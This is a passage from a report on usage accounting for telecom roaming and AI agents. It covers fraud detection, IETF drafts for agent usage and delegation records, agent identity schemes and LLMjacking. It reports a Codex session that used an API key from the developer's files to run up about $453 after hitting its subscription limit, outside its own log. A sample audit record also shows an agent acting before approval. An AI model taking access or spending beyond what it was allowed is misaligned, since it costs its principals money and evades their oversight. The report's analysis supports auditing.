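The visited operator has a different problem because it doesn't know the visiting devices, and many of them are machines. In *Where Things Roam*, Lutu, Jun and colleagues (2020) studied the roaming devices on a UK mobile network. Their slides for RIPE, a forum for European network operators, describe 22 days of data from April 2019 covering about 30 million devices. Only 27% of the devices visiting from foreign operators belonged to people, and most of the rest were machines such as meters and vehicles.

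The team sorted the devices using two pieces of information that a network already receives and that don't depend on how much a device uses the network. The first is a code for the device's manufacturer and model, which they looked up in a GSMA database. The second is the access point name, which identifies the service the device is requesting and often differs between a company's machines and its phone customers.

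Operators can detect fraud more easily when they know what kind of device is using a SIM card, because they know what usage to expect. A person could have good reason to make twenty calls to Latvia in an evening, but even one such call from a SIM card that belongs in an electricity meter justifies a check. A thief who puts the meter's SIM card into a phone also changes the device code, and the visited operator can see that before the thief runs up any charges.

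The method shows what kind of device is visiting, but not who is using it or why. If a thief uses the American woman's phone with her SIM card still in it, the network receives the same codes as when she uses it herself.

### Two European rules that act on usage

European Union law also requires operators to use their records to protect customers from running up large roaming bills. Regulation (EU) 2022/612 sets a default limit of €50 a month before tax on a customer's charges for roaming data. The operator must send a warning at 80% of the limit and, when the customer reaches it, a message explaining how to continue. If the customer doesn't ask to continue, the operator has to stop the data service and the charges, whereas a High Usage Report only gives an alert about spending.

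Most customers pay no extra for roaming inside the EU, so the cap matters mainly elsewhere. Suppose an Austrian watches films in Morocco at €0.10 a megabyte and uses 1,000 megabytes an hour. That costs €100 an hour, the same rate as the phone thief's. The warning comes after 24 minutes and the cut-off after 30. If the operator relied on records that were four hours old, it wouldn't notice the problem until the bill had reached €400. It therefore has to measure the use as it happens, which it can do when the data passes through its own equipment. The law makes an exception for countries outside the EU where the visited operator doesn't allow real-time monitoring. A cap on the seed merchant's $300 picture orders would need equally fast measurement.

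The cap would not have stopped the thief in Bergen even if his victim had been European, because it covers data and he was making calls. A thief who used data might reply to the message and ask to continue, since it arrives on the phone he is using.

The second rule works over months. Since 2017 European operators have had to let customers roam in other EU countries at domestic prices, so someone could buy a SIM card where prices are low and use it permanently where they are high. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/2286 lets operators apply a "fair use" test, for which BEREC (2017) issued guidelines. If, over a period of at least four months, a customer has spent more time abroad than at home and most of their use was also abroad, the operator may send a warning. The customer then has at least two weeks to change the pattern before the operator can add a small surcharge.

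Suppose a student buys a SIM card in Poland and moves to Sweden. Over 120 days, she spends 100 in Sweden and uses 90 of her 110 gigabytes there, so she fails both parts of the test. A Polish lorry driver who spends 70 of the 120 days abroad passes because he uses most of his data at home. A customer who uses 300 gigabytes at home and 200 on holiday also passes. The test compares customers' use abroad with their own use at home, so heavy use alone doesn't count against anybody. A single day's records could not distinguish the student from a tourist. The operator can watch for four months because it loses only a little money each day, whereas a thief would cause ruinous losses in that time.

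### The fraud that remains

Revenue share fraud has continued long after the 2008 reform. GLF (2025), a network of executives from large international carriers, surveyed its members and found that 67% were seeing a high volume of it, up from 48% the year before. It attributes the increase to calls from roaming phones. But only about 28 companies answered, so five or six of them could account for the whole rise, and the figure has fluctuated between 48% and 67% since 2021. In the same survey, 52% of carriers said that fraudulent voice traffic as a whole had decreased.

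Estimates in dollars are no more reliable. The Communications Fraud Control Association, an industry body, estimated losses from revenue share fraud at $6.1 billion in its 2017 survey, according to Sahin and Francillon. For telecom fraud of every kind, TNS's *The telecom fraud landscape in 2026* quotes the same body's totals of $38.95 billion for 2023 and $41.82 billion for 2025. These figures are based on what companies think they have lost. Related estimates can also change sharply. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* reports that one organisation's estimate of worldwide losses to scams fell from $1.03 trillion to $442 billion in a single year. None of these totals measure how much fraud NRTRDE prevented, because nobody knows what the losses would have been without it.

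The fraud persists partly because fraudsters change numbers faster than operators can list them. The two largest providers that Sahin and Francillon followed kept a test number on their sites for about five days on average, and together they added more than 6,000 new ones a day. The destinations change too. AB Handshake's *AB Fraud Report Q1 2026* (2026) found unusually high shares of fraud in calls to holiday islands such as Saint Kitts and Nevis.

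Some operators have tried blocking whole countries. After fraudsters diverted calls to Pacific islands in 2005, operators elsewhere blocked all calls to the islands. The islands lost revenue from incoming calls, and people there, who had done nothing wrong, could not be reached from parts of the world. The GSMA now advises its members to weigh the risk of fraud against the disruption to legitimate customers before blocking a range of numbers.

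Fraud is also moving to services that call records don't cover. The forecasting firm Juniper Research predicted that losses from fraudulent roaming data would exceed $8 billion by 2028 (cited in TechCentral, 2023).

The reason that is hardest to address is financial. In the $1 call, the honest transit company earned its 20 cents whether or not the call was fraudulent, and it had no loss to make it suspicious. Better records for the home operator don't change that. GLF says the fraud persists partly because some carriers don't stop payments along the route once somebody has reported it. If every company withheld the money, the number provider would have nothing to share with the thief. But each company would have to act against its own short-term interest, relying on a report from an operator several links away, and often after it had already paid the next company in the chain. In GLF's survey,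 only 48% of carriers succeeded in more than 40% of their disputes.

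## What a shared usage record for an AI agent would contain

Roaming operators count the same few things, mainly seconds, bytes and calls, and every record can be traced to a home operator that has to pay. The three suppliers in the frost survey count tokens, pictures and machine hours, and none of them records the task. Internet engineers first faced this problem when people still used dial-up, and in 2026 several groups proposed agent usage records based on that earlier work.

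### Start and stop records for dial-up users

In the 1990s, a traveller could dial a local internet provider abroad and have her provider at home pay for the connection. A 1997 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, listed the accounting problems this raised, including the need for a standard record format and a way to pass batches of records between providers.

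Providers built working systems on a protocol called RADIUS, and *RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) specifies its records. Suppose the traveller stays connected for 25 minutes. When she connects, the local provider's equipment sends a start record with her user name and a session number. When she hangs up, it sends a stop record with the same session number. The stop record can also give the length of the session (1,500 seconds), the bytes and packets in each direction, and one of 18 reasons for the ending, such as an idle timeout or a reboot. The totals appear only in the stop record, so a session that never ended would produce none. Aboba and colleagues describe interim records, which fill this gap as partial records do for long phone calls.

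RADIUS records can also include how many seconds the equipment has been trying to send them, which lets the recipient work out part of the reporting delay. When a user opens several connections at once, each has its own session number, but all share a second number and a running count. In Rigney's example the count reaches four, so the recipient has the complete set once four stop records have arrived. A seed merchant whose agent had split the frost survey into four subtasks could use the same check to see whether one was still running.

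One of Rigney's rules is less helpful for oversight. Under it, users who receive service without authentication should not generate accounting records, so somebody who bypasses the login can use the network without appearing in the accounts.

The local provider finds the right company to send a record to from the traveller's user name, which has two parts like an email address. The second part names her home provider. The record may pass through an intermediary, and RADIUS protects each leg separately, so a dishonest intermediary could change the 1,500 seconds to 2,500 before passing the record on. Aboba and colleagues wanted protection that stays attached to the record, along with receipts and a limit on processing delay. They compared the protocols of the time with the needs of different kinds of accounting. For fraud detection and roaming between domains, their table has the entry "No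 existing protocol".

They also recommend reporting running totals instead of changes. Suppose a supplier reports an agent's token use as 100, then 250, then 400. If the second message gets lost, the third still gives the right total. If the supplier instead reports increases of 100, 150 and 150, losing the second message leaves the recipient with a total of 250 instead of 400.

### The four objects in the 2026 draft

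Zhang and colleagues name both documents as inspirations for their Internet-Draft on usage accounting for agents, which adds a way to connect records to a task and to evidence. Their design relies on *agent gateways*, programs that sit between agents and the services they use and can record the calls that pass through. The system has four kinds of object.

An *accounting context* identifies the task, much as a builder's job number connects invoices from several suppliers to one house. It can also specify the agent, the party it acts for, the permissions or quota that apply, and how long the context is valid. If the merchant's gateway opened a context for the frost survey and all three suppliers put the context's number on their records, the five identical picture orders and twenty machine rentals would appear together under one task.

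The draft recommends most of the fields but does not require them, and its sample context leaves out both the agent and the party it acts for. The sample does include a validity period, from 06:00 to 12:00 on 7 May 2026. This could help with oversight, because a record from 15:00 that day would show that an agent was still working three hours after the period ended.

A *metering profile* sets out what the parties will count and how. For each quantity, it gives the unit and the method, such as whether a gateway observed the value, estimated it or took it from the provider. A profile for the frost survey would list tokens, pictures and machine-seconds. It would also specify whether suppliers send records one at a time, in batches or as summaries, or don't share them. If two parties have no compatible profile, the gateway may refuse the work, keep its records local or send a minimal summary.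 In the last two cases, the work can go ahead, but the other party gets little or nothing to check.

A *usage event record* describes a single event, such as a model call or the delegation of a subtask. The draft has eleven categories of event, including planning, tool calls, checks on results and steps in a workflow. Retries belong to the workflow category, so the records could label the merchant's repeated picture orders as retries, provided the software that writes the records recognises them.

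An *evidence reference* points to something that supports the record, such as a signature, a receipt or a person's confirmation. It can contain a *digest*, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A company can send the digest of a log, keep the log private, and produce the log in a later dispute to show that it has not been rewritten. If the evidence is unavailable, the record must state this. Zhang and colleagues also forbid recipients to treat a record as verified just because its format is correct.

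These objects address part of the complaint from 2000, since signatures can stay with a record as it passes through intermediaries. But the draft sets no limit on delay, so a supplier that sent its records once a month would still comply. It recommends only that recipients keep the time each record arrived, which makes the delay measurable. Mobile operators had to agree on a four-hour limit before their fraud records became useful.

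### A model call of 3,204 tokens

The draft's examples concern a fault in a mobile network. At 06:12:43 an agent has a tool analyse a log, and two seconds later it calls a language model to help with the diagnosis. The record of the model call contains these main entries:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Context | acctx-20260507-001 | The task to which the call belongs |
| Agent | core-network-diagnosis | The program that made the call |
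| Model | diagnosis-llm-v1 | The resource it used |
| Observation point | agw-east-1 | The gateway that recorded the call |
| Input tokens | 1,832 | Text the agent sent |
| Output tokens | 412 | Text of the answer |
| Reasoning tokens | 960 | Text the model produced while working out the answer |
| Total tokens | 3,204 | 1,832 + 412 + 960 |
| Status | Completed | The call finished, whether or not the diagnosis was right |
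| Sequence | 38, with a digest of record 37 | The record's place in the series |
| Evidence | A receipt, by its digest | Support for the record |

The sequence entry protects against tampering. If somebody later deletes or changes record 37, its digest will no longer match the one in record 38. But a company that controls the whole series can change record 37 and recalculate every later digest without being detected, unless somebody else already holds a copy. This is another reason for each party to keep its own records.

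The gateway observed that a call took place, but it copied all three token counts from the company that ran the model. The sample metering profile describes these counts as "provider-reported", so the gateway is not an independent witness to them, even though it is the observation point. The sample context also requires signatures, but neither of the two sample records has a signature field. The samples are only illustrations, but a working system would have to resolve both issues.

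### Corrections, disputes and the draft's status

Records can be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a late message, a badly set clock or a task cancelled halfway. Zhang and colleagues require a correction to point to the original record and state whether it replaces, amends, reverses or annotates it. A dispute record should list the disputed records, the company that issued them, the reason for the dispute, the evidence and the current status.

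The draft has no sample dispute or correction, but the frost survey can illustrate both. Suppose the server company records five hours for a machine that stopped after three. The merchant sends a dispute record and attaches a digest of its own log. If the server company agrees, it issues a correction that replaces five hours with three, and anyone who audits the series later can see both figures. If it disagrees, the dispute stays open, because the draft excludes arbitration, liability and compensation. Unlike a roaming contract, the draft also sets no deadlines for objecting or reaching agreement. The merchant and its suppliers would have to add such terms to their own contracts.

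The draft by Zhang and colleagues had little institutional support. All five authors work for AsiaInfo Technologies, a company in Beijing, and the IETF listed the draft as an individual submission, with no working group behind it. The first version was still the only one in late August 2026, and it expired on 8 November. There was some wider interest in the subject. The IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)*, a request for a discussion session, lists experts from AsiaInfo, Alibaba, Huawei and IBM as possible speakers. But the draft reports no implementation or exchange of records between two companies.

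### Units that do not add up

Unlike the seconds and bytes that telephone companies record, tokens differ from one model to another. Each model splits text using its own list of word pieces, so the same instruction from the merchant might come to 1,000 tokens in one model and 1,250 in another. If the merchant switched from the first model to the second, its records would show 25% more use for the same text. A large model also generally uses more computation per token than a small one.

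Even the sum in the sample record depends on the convention that reasoning tokens are separate from output tokens. A provider that counted reasoning as part of the output would report 412 + 960 = 1,372 output tokens for the same call. A gateway that then added the 960 reasoning tokens again would get a total of 4,164, which is 30% too high. The draft lists these quantities as examples without stating whether they may overlap.

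To compare different resources, Zhang and colleagues propose a *standard compute unit*. In general, such a unit would work like this:

total use = Σ (*k* × *n*)

Here *n* is the amount of each resource used, and *k* is a conversion factor for how much computation one unit of it requires. The draft leaves the factors to whoever writes the metering profile. In its example, the tool that analyses the log runs for 1.84 seconds and uses 1,200 units. Another company could choose a factor that makes the same work come to 300 units. An alarm set by the merchant at 1,000 units per call would then go off for the first company but not for the second. The draft recommends that profiles using this kind of unit refer to a conversion table, but its sample profile doesn't. Roaming operators don't have this problem with the SDR, because they can all take their exchange rates from the same official source.

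The record could instead measure usage in money, which would let the merchant easily add $15, $300 and $60. But prices change, and if the model company halved its price, the agent could use twice as many tokens for the same bill.

The lack of a common unit may matter less for oversight than for calculating a task's total use or comparing suppliers, which both require one. The merchant could still detect runaway activity by comparing the use of each resource with its expected amount, in that resource's own unit. This would reveal, for example, that an agent had bought 300 pictures for a survey that called for 60.

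Token counts are harder to verify without an independent meter. The merchant's gateway has the text the agent sent and the answer it received, so it can recount the 1,832 input tokens and 412 output tokens if the provider publishes the list of word pieces it counts as tokens. The draft allows the provider to keep the reasoning private, and if it does, the merchant has to trust the provider's count of the 960 reasoning tokens, which are 30% of the total.

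A gateway could at least time the call. If the model normally produces about 100 tokens a second, 1,372 tokens of reasoning and answer should take around 14 seconds, so a reply after three seconds would make the figure doubtful. Speeds vary with the load on the provider's machines, so this would catch only large errors. Any such check also depends on the merchant keeping good records of its own. Aboba and colleagues require audit data to be at least as reliable as the accounting being examined.

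Sometimes the supplier is the one that can't see the use. The IETF's *HTTP Usage Reporting* (2026), another Internet-Draft, concerns web content that a customer has saved and reuses without requesting it again from the website. The customer would report this use itself, for billing and reconciliation. The draft calls this "good-faith" accounting and includes no means of enforcement. A satellite company that charged for every analysis of a picture would be in the same position, since only the merchant knows how often its agent opens the file.

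### Payment tied to proof that the work was done

Withholding payment until the seller has shown that it did the work can make records more reliable. In *Agent-OSI*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a system around HTTP 402, a code that a web server can return when a request requires payment.

In the frost survey it would work as follows. The agent asks the data company for sixty pictures. The company answers with the code and a signed quote for $300, which includes an expiry time and a single-use number. The agent pays into escrow, where a program on a blockchain holds the money. The agent then sends the company a receipt that includes a digest of the request, so nobody can use the same payment for a different order. The company checks the receipt, prepares the pictures and signs a digest of its log of the work. The agent gets a reference to the pictures, and the escrow program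 releases the money once the evidence meets the agreed conditions.

Xu and colleagues built a prototype in which one agent buys an image from another. The selling agent generated the images on a computer with a single graphics card, and the payments ran on a private test blockchain. Over 100 trials, producing and delivering an image typically took 4.1 seconds, and confirming the payment took 1.8 seconds. When the buyer wanted only a small piece of data, the payment accounted for about 98% of the waiting time. The blockchain handled about 40 transactions a second, and each sale needs one transaction to lock the money and another to release it, so the system completed at most about 20 sales a second. An agent that makes thousands of small calls would need to pay for them in batches.

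The researchers also report that their design uses about 51% less "gas", the measure that determines blockchain fees, than a design that puts more of the sale on the blockchain. Each sale uses 159,000 units instead of 326,000. A supplier that sends ordinary invoices pays no blockchain fees.

The experiment tested payment much more thoroughly than proof. In the prototype, the seller signs a log that it wrote itself. The signature shows who wrote the log and that nobody has changed it since, but the log could still be false. Stronger methods exist, but they have drawbacks. Special hardware can confirm which program it is running with little delay, but the buyer has to trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses. Mathematical proofs can show that a computation was correct, but for neural networks they take orders of magnitude more time and memory than the computation itself. Xu and colleagues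 leave open how to detect a seller that declares an honest way of metering and then misstates the amount. The prototype also doesn't withhold the goods until the payment has gone through, since anybody with an image's identifier can download it.

This system would accept all five of the merchant's picture orders. The data company delivered the pictures five times, so each order would have its own valid quote, payment and proof. But identical requests produce identical digests, provided they contain no changing detail such as the time. Someone with no right to read the orders could therefore still notice from the digests that the agent had placed the same one five times.

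*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for marketplaces where agents trade with each other. The marketplace would hold the money in escrow and check each delivery automatically.

### Records of permission instead of quantity

The Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) concentrates on who allowed what and leaves out quantities. It has four types of record. Interaction records contain a user's requests and approvals, and action records describe what an agent did to another system. Delegation records show one party passing authority to another, and authorisation transition records show a change in what somebody may do.

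In the example records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, using a permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a second agent permission to send email until 10:30. At 10:02 the user approves a change from read-only to read-and-write calendar access. The examples probably aren't meant to form one story, but they all share a trace number, and read together they show two problems. The agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user's approval, and it passed on an email permission that no record shows it had. An auditor could find both problems by comparing the records, but a bill for the same few minutes would look normal.

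The payroll file in the frost survey is a similar case. The usage record would show a few hundred tokens. An action record would show that the agent had opened the file, and the authorisation records would show that nobody had given it permission. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, the service that holds the file writes its own record of the request as it arrived, so the design doesn't rely on the agent to report it. The design doesn't help if the service refuses to write the record, or if the operators of all the systems involved collude to hide what happened.

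Permission records and usage records would be more useful together. Both drafts provide for a trace number, so in principle somebody could link the token counts in one set of records to the actions in the other, but neither draft explains how. The auditing draft is also at an early stage. Its field names are placeholders, it lists eleven remaining pieces of specification work, and it reports no implementation. It expired on 19 November 2026.

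### Agents as network entities

The records described so far come from the companies that sell services or from the gateways that agents pass through. In their white paper, Li and colleagues want communication networks to recognise agents too, as a mobile network recognises its subscribers. They point out that an agent can move from a laptop to a cloud server mid-task, and that several agents can share one device, so a network address doesn't reliably identify an agent. They would give each agent an identity that stays the same when it moves, and link its resource use to the party it acts for and the task it received. Companies would then reconcile the records from different networks and services.

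The white paper places resource accounting under security, alongside access control and auditing, rather than under payment. One of its aims is to protect networks against "uncontrolled task propagation and excessive resource consumption", which is close to runaway activity. It suggests attaching an agent number and a task number to data packets as one possible technique.

If the merchant's network operator could read those numbers, it would see the agent's traffic to all three suppliers, which no supplier can, and it would have no stake in their bills. But it would be counting bytes, which are a poor guide to what an agent has used. A satellite picture may be many megabytes, while the answer to a model call that used 960 reasoning tokens fits into a few kilobytes. Four rented machines can run for five hours while sending almost nothing. The white paper doesn't define a usage record or a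 unit that would solve this, and it presents no working version of the system it describes.

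## Tracing recorded use to a responsible party

The usage record that Zhang and colleagues drafted has fields for the agent and for the party it acts for. A supplier can fill them in only if it knows who both are, and often all it has is an API key. Anyone who wants to stop a misbehaving agent has to trace that key to the responsible party. Three incidents from July 2026 show how this tracing can fail.

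### What a record can identify

A usage record can identify four different things. The *credential* is the secret that the caller presented, such as an API key or a password. The *program* is the software that made the call. The *agent* is the system that decided to make it, and the responsible party is whoever the agent was working for. In the frost survey they look like this:

| What the record identifies | In the frost survey | Why the trail may stop there |
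|---|---|---|
| Credential | The merchant's API key | Anyone who copies the key can use it |
| Program | A script that orders pictures | An agent can write and run a new script in seconds |
| Agent | The agent doing the survey | Several agents can share one key |
| Responsible party | The merchant | The owner of the key may have had nothing to do with the call |

Suppliers record the credential because they need it to bill customers. The program may also send them a name for itself, but a programmer can set that name to anything.

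On a mobile network the four are closer together, because a SIM card is much harder to copy than an API key, which is only a line of text.

### A $453 bill that was missing from the agent's log

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer who posts as dev112 on OpenAI's forum described an unexpected bill. The developer had split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and was paying for them with a ChatGPT subscription. The developer told each session to keep working until its share was complete and not to use the ChatGPT website. The developer didn't mention OpenAI's API, which charges by the token, because they had no plan to use it.

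One session used up its subscription allowance. Codex displayed a notice offering the choice to pay for more or wait until 25 July, and nobody chose to pay. But the session had also written Python scripts that called the API directly, using a key from the settings file of the developer's own app, a few folders above the one where the session was working. On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453.

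The developer believes that the session turned to the paid key because it had reached its limit. The line numbers in the post make this less certain, since they place the code of one script at the top of the saved transcript and the limit notice at the very end. The session may have been using the key before its allowance ran out. Either way, four sets of records covered the same day, and none of them was complete:

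| Record | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's request log | Calls under the subscription | Every paid call |
| OpenAI's usage export | 1,917 requests, the key, the model and the day | Which session or script made them |
| Google's spending chart | A jump in spending at the same time | How much of it came from the scripts |
| The session's transcript | The scripts and their purpose | The total use and its cost |

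Codex's log covered only the requests that Codex made. The scripts ran as separate programs and called OpenAI under the app's key, so Codex's only action was to start them. Coding agents constantly start scripts in their normal work. The developer found the calls on the billing dashboard, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such traffic as API use.

Google was involved because the scripts could also use Gemini, its model, with another key from the same file. OpenAI had no record of the Gemini calls and Google had none of the OpenAI calls. The developer was the only one who could see both bills, and even the developer couldn't work out the full cost, because the app's ordinary customers were using the same Gemini key. If the app normally cost $12 a day and Google charged $50 on 19 July, the scripts probably cost about $38, but a busy day for the app would look the same.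 (These amounts are invented, because the post gives none for Google.)

Matching the records also took some care. The developer's notes placed one batch of calls on the morning of 20 July, while OpenAI's export placed it between 22:17 and 23:22 on 19 July, because the notes used local time and the export used Universal Time. When OpenAI's support staff asked for the identification numbers of a few requests, the developer had none, because the account had not been set to log requests and the setting doesn't work retroactively.

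In this case the key and the agent both belonged to the developer's organisation, so the responsible party was easy to find. Finding the agent was harder, because the bill could not show which of the ten sessions had written the scripts, or even that an agent was involved. The transcript showed both, but the developer admits that it survived by luck.

The developer now recommends a separate key for each service, so that the key on the bill shows where the calls came from. This identifies agents only when each agent can reach its own key and no others, so it would have solved the problem with Google's bill only if the agent had been unable to read the app's key. A bill that lists the app's key for the agent's calls is more misleading than one that lists a shared key, because the developer would start by looking for a fault in the app.

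The evidence comes from one person, though the post includes billing exports and transcript excerpts. OpenAI's staff closed the discussion by saying they were reviewing the case. Another forum user observed that the system had treated access to a paid key as permission to spend money. The bill recorded only the use, so it couldn't show that mistake.

### When the record names the victim

*LLMjacking* is the use of somebody else's access to large language models, usually with stolen credentials. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. By November 2026 the practice had grown enough for Google Cloud to publish a long report on it, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, based on incidents its investigators had handled that year.

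The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies. According to Google figures quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anybody cut off access. In one case, the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

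Some attackers use the stolen access themselves, while others sell it. One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in charges. Each customer's call goes through the reseller to the model company, which records it under the victim's account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that such resellers pool stolen credentials, hide where requests come from, and meter their customers' use. So the criminals may well have accurate records of each customer's use.

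Recorded use may not even be traceable to the victim's staff. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating accounts in the victim's cloud service and deleting them soon after. A usage record from such an account identifies a deleted credential that nobody at the company issued. The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to follow the growing cost, and so may have known more about the bill than the company did.

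A small Polish company that runs a taxi dispatch service had a similar experience on 10 July 2026. The company reports in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026) that somebody made 1,041,183 requests to Gemini through its account in 90 minutes, with almost no traffic before or after. It says that Google's trust and safety team flagged the account, but the staff who reviewed the bill found "no evidence of abuse".

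Both conclusions are understandable if the two teams were looking at different things. A bill with a valid credential on it doesn't show who was using the credential. The taxi company's bill and the Codex developer's bill each show a real customer, a working key and a sudden rise in use. Yet the developer's own agent caused one rise, and the taxi company blames an outsider for the other. The taxi company's larger number of requests doesn't prove that an outsider made them, since a faulty program of its own could also have made a million calls in an hour and a half.

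To tell the two apart, an investigator needs other information, such as the caller's network address or a log of the calls that the customer's own programs made. Sometimes a single call is enough to show that something is wrong, as it was for several affected Google customers who had never activated the AI services that appeared on their bills. Google advises companies to treat any unapproved activation of such a service as a critical security incident, which would warn them before the charges grow.

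### Proposed identities for agents

Several groups want agents to present better proof of identity than a line of text that can be copied. Their proposals differ mainly in who would vouch for the agent: a mobile operator, the company using the agent, or a chain of organisations that pass work to one another.

Barros (2025), in *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, suggests giving agents the same kind of identity that phones have. An eSIM is a SIM that an operator can program remotely, normally on a chip inside the device. Barros would keep the chip in the operator's data centre and let the agent use it from a distance. In the frost survey, it would work like this:

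1. The merchant registers the agent with a mobile operator, which creates an IMSI and a secret key for it in secure hardware.
2. The agent contacts the data company, which replies with a random number as a challenge.
3. The agent forwards the challenge to the operator, with signed evidence of the software environment it is running in.
4. The operator checks the evidence and any limits, such as ten requests a minute. Its hardware then uses the secret key to calculate the answer.
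5. The agent passes the answer to the data company, which now knows that it is dealing with the merchant's registered agent.

The agent never holds the secret key, so nobody can steal the key from it. The operator keeps a log of every use and can switch off the identity at once. But someone who took control of the agent's approved environment could still send challenges from there. The log would also be a poor guide to how much the agent bought after identifying itself, because it counts how often the agent did so.

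Barros presents this as a concept and has not built it. Mobile network standards are a large obstacle, because they tie each eSIM to a physical chip with its own number and are designed for devices that have a radio. They contain no procedure for issuing an eSIM to software. They are also designed for devices that keep their identity for months or years, while some agents exist for less than a second. The data company would also have to trust what a mobile operator tells it about the operator's customers, which would require contracts that don't exist today.

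GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) starts from the company instead. GLEIF is the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies and other organisations in financial transactions. It proposes attaching *Agent Mandate Credentials* to its existing digitally signed version of the identifier. These would show which organisation an agent acts for and what the agent may do. The merchant's agent might carry one that lets it spend up to $300 on satellite pictures before Friday. The data company could check the signatures and trace them to the merchant's registered business, even if it had never heard of the merchant.

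This comes closest to identifying the responsible party directly, but GLEIF acknowledges that much remains undecided. The agent that receives the credential is itself hard to define, because it consists of a model, instructions, tools and data, any of which may change, and it can include further agents. If the merchant replaces the model, it isn't obvious whether the existing credential still applies. Some practitioners told GLEIF that it would be enough to check the agent's rights at each step and trace them to the party that granted them, without giving the agent a permanent identity.

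Another open question is whether a cloud provider, the company using the agent, or an outside service should issue the credentials. GLEIF prefers the company using the agent, because that company is delegating its authority. GLEIF hasn't settled the form of the credential either, though it leans towards treating the agent as an extension of a particular employee's identity. It also expects companies to issue and cancel these credentials very often, sometimes mid-task, which would be difficult if an outside body had to approve each one.

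Knowing the company behind an agent also doesn't settle who has to pay. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who took part in GLEIF's workshop, counted five parties in a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment start-up and the bank. When software starts the payment, each party's obligations are unclear unless somebody has defined them. GLEIF thinks responsibility can be assigned under existing law, but that courts and companies need better evidence of who authorised what. It has an interest in this conclusion, since its own identifiers would provide some of that evidence.

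The third proposal covers work that passes from one organisation to another. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, an Internet-Draft by Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), defines a record for each handover. The record identifies both agents and the domains that issued their credentials, and gives the time, the permissions granted and their expiry. A digest links it to the earlier records in the chain.

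The draft also has a rule for how much authority the receiving agent gets:

effective permissions = *D* ∩ *O* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set count. *D* is what the first agent may pass on, *O* is what the second agent's own credential allows, *G* is what the first agent actually granted for this task, and *P* is what the organisation receiving the request allows outsiders to do. Suppose the merchant's agent hands the picture orders to a specialist agent at another company:

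| Set | Permissions |
|---|---|
| *D* | Buy pictures, rent machines |
| *O* | Buy pictures, buy weather data |
| *G* | Buy pictures |
| *P* | Buy pictures, search the catalogue |

The specialist agent is only allowed to buy pictures. If it passed the work on again, the next agent could have the same permissions or fewer. The data company could follow the records from the specialist agent to the merchant's agent and on to the merchant's domain. The required entries identify only agents and domains, so finding the person who set the task depends on the merchant's internal records. Unlike a home operator, the merchant's domain wouldn't automatically owe anybody money.

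Diaconu and colleagues also consider a "rogue domain", an organisation that issues false credentials, either deliberately or because somebody has broken into it. The signatures on these credentials would pass every check even though their contents were false. Their draft is a work in progress and expires in February 2027.

All three schemes depend on suppliers rejecting callers without such an identity. The draft by Diaconu and colleagues cites a 2026 measurement finding that a large share of Internet servers offering tools to agents require no authentication. As long as OpenAI and Google accept a plain API key, a script that has found one can use it without an eSIM, a mandate or a delegation record. Even if the Codex developer had given all ten sessions perfect credentials, the $453 would still have appeared under the app's key.

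### How 75 cents exposed an intruder

Even when a record identifies the wrong party or nobody, comparing it with another record can show that somebody is using resources without permission. The best-known example comes from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, almost forty years before the Codex case. The laboratory charged its scientists for time on shared computers, and in August 1986 the accounts were out by 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Malicious Life, a podcast on the history of computer security, describes the discrepancy as a gap between the computer time the scientists had used that month and a second figure that should have matched it.

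Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who was working on the laboratory's computers, investigated. In Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, he explains that somebody had created a new account without a billing address. The accounting program could see that the account had used the computer but had nobody to charge. With invented totals, the sum would look like this:

Δ = $2,400.75 of recorded use − $2,400.00 charged to known users = $0.75

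The 75-cent difference stood out because the expected difference was zero. A modern company would probably miss it. In Acharya's example, almost half of the 7.4% difference had innocent causes, so a company with a $10,000 bill and similar differences would have no reason to look into 75 cents.

The same comparison works much better when the numbers are far apart, as they were for the Codex developer. The agent's log contained no paid calls, but OpenAI's bill listed 1,917. An LLMjacking victim that logs all its own calls would find a similar gap. In both cases the comparison would show that calls had bypassed the log, but not whether an agent or a thief had made them.

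Stoll had the same difficulty. The laboratory deleted the faulty account, but the trouble continued, and the staff noticed somebody with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. This was possible because the laboratory kept both sets of figures itself. An intruder with enough control over one organisation's computers can make its records agree. The same man also broke into the University of Bremen in Germany, where he switched the accounting off.

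The intruder couldn't do this to other organisations' records, which proved the most useful. Soon after the accounting error, the National Computer Security Center reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. With a court order and the telephone company's help, investigators traced some of the intruder's connections to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. The contractor had evidently paid for the calls without asking what they were for. By comparing the bills with other sites' logs, Stoll found further targets, dates and times, and learned that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed anything.

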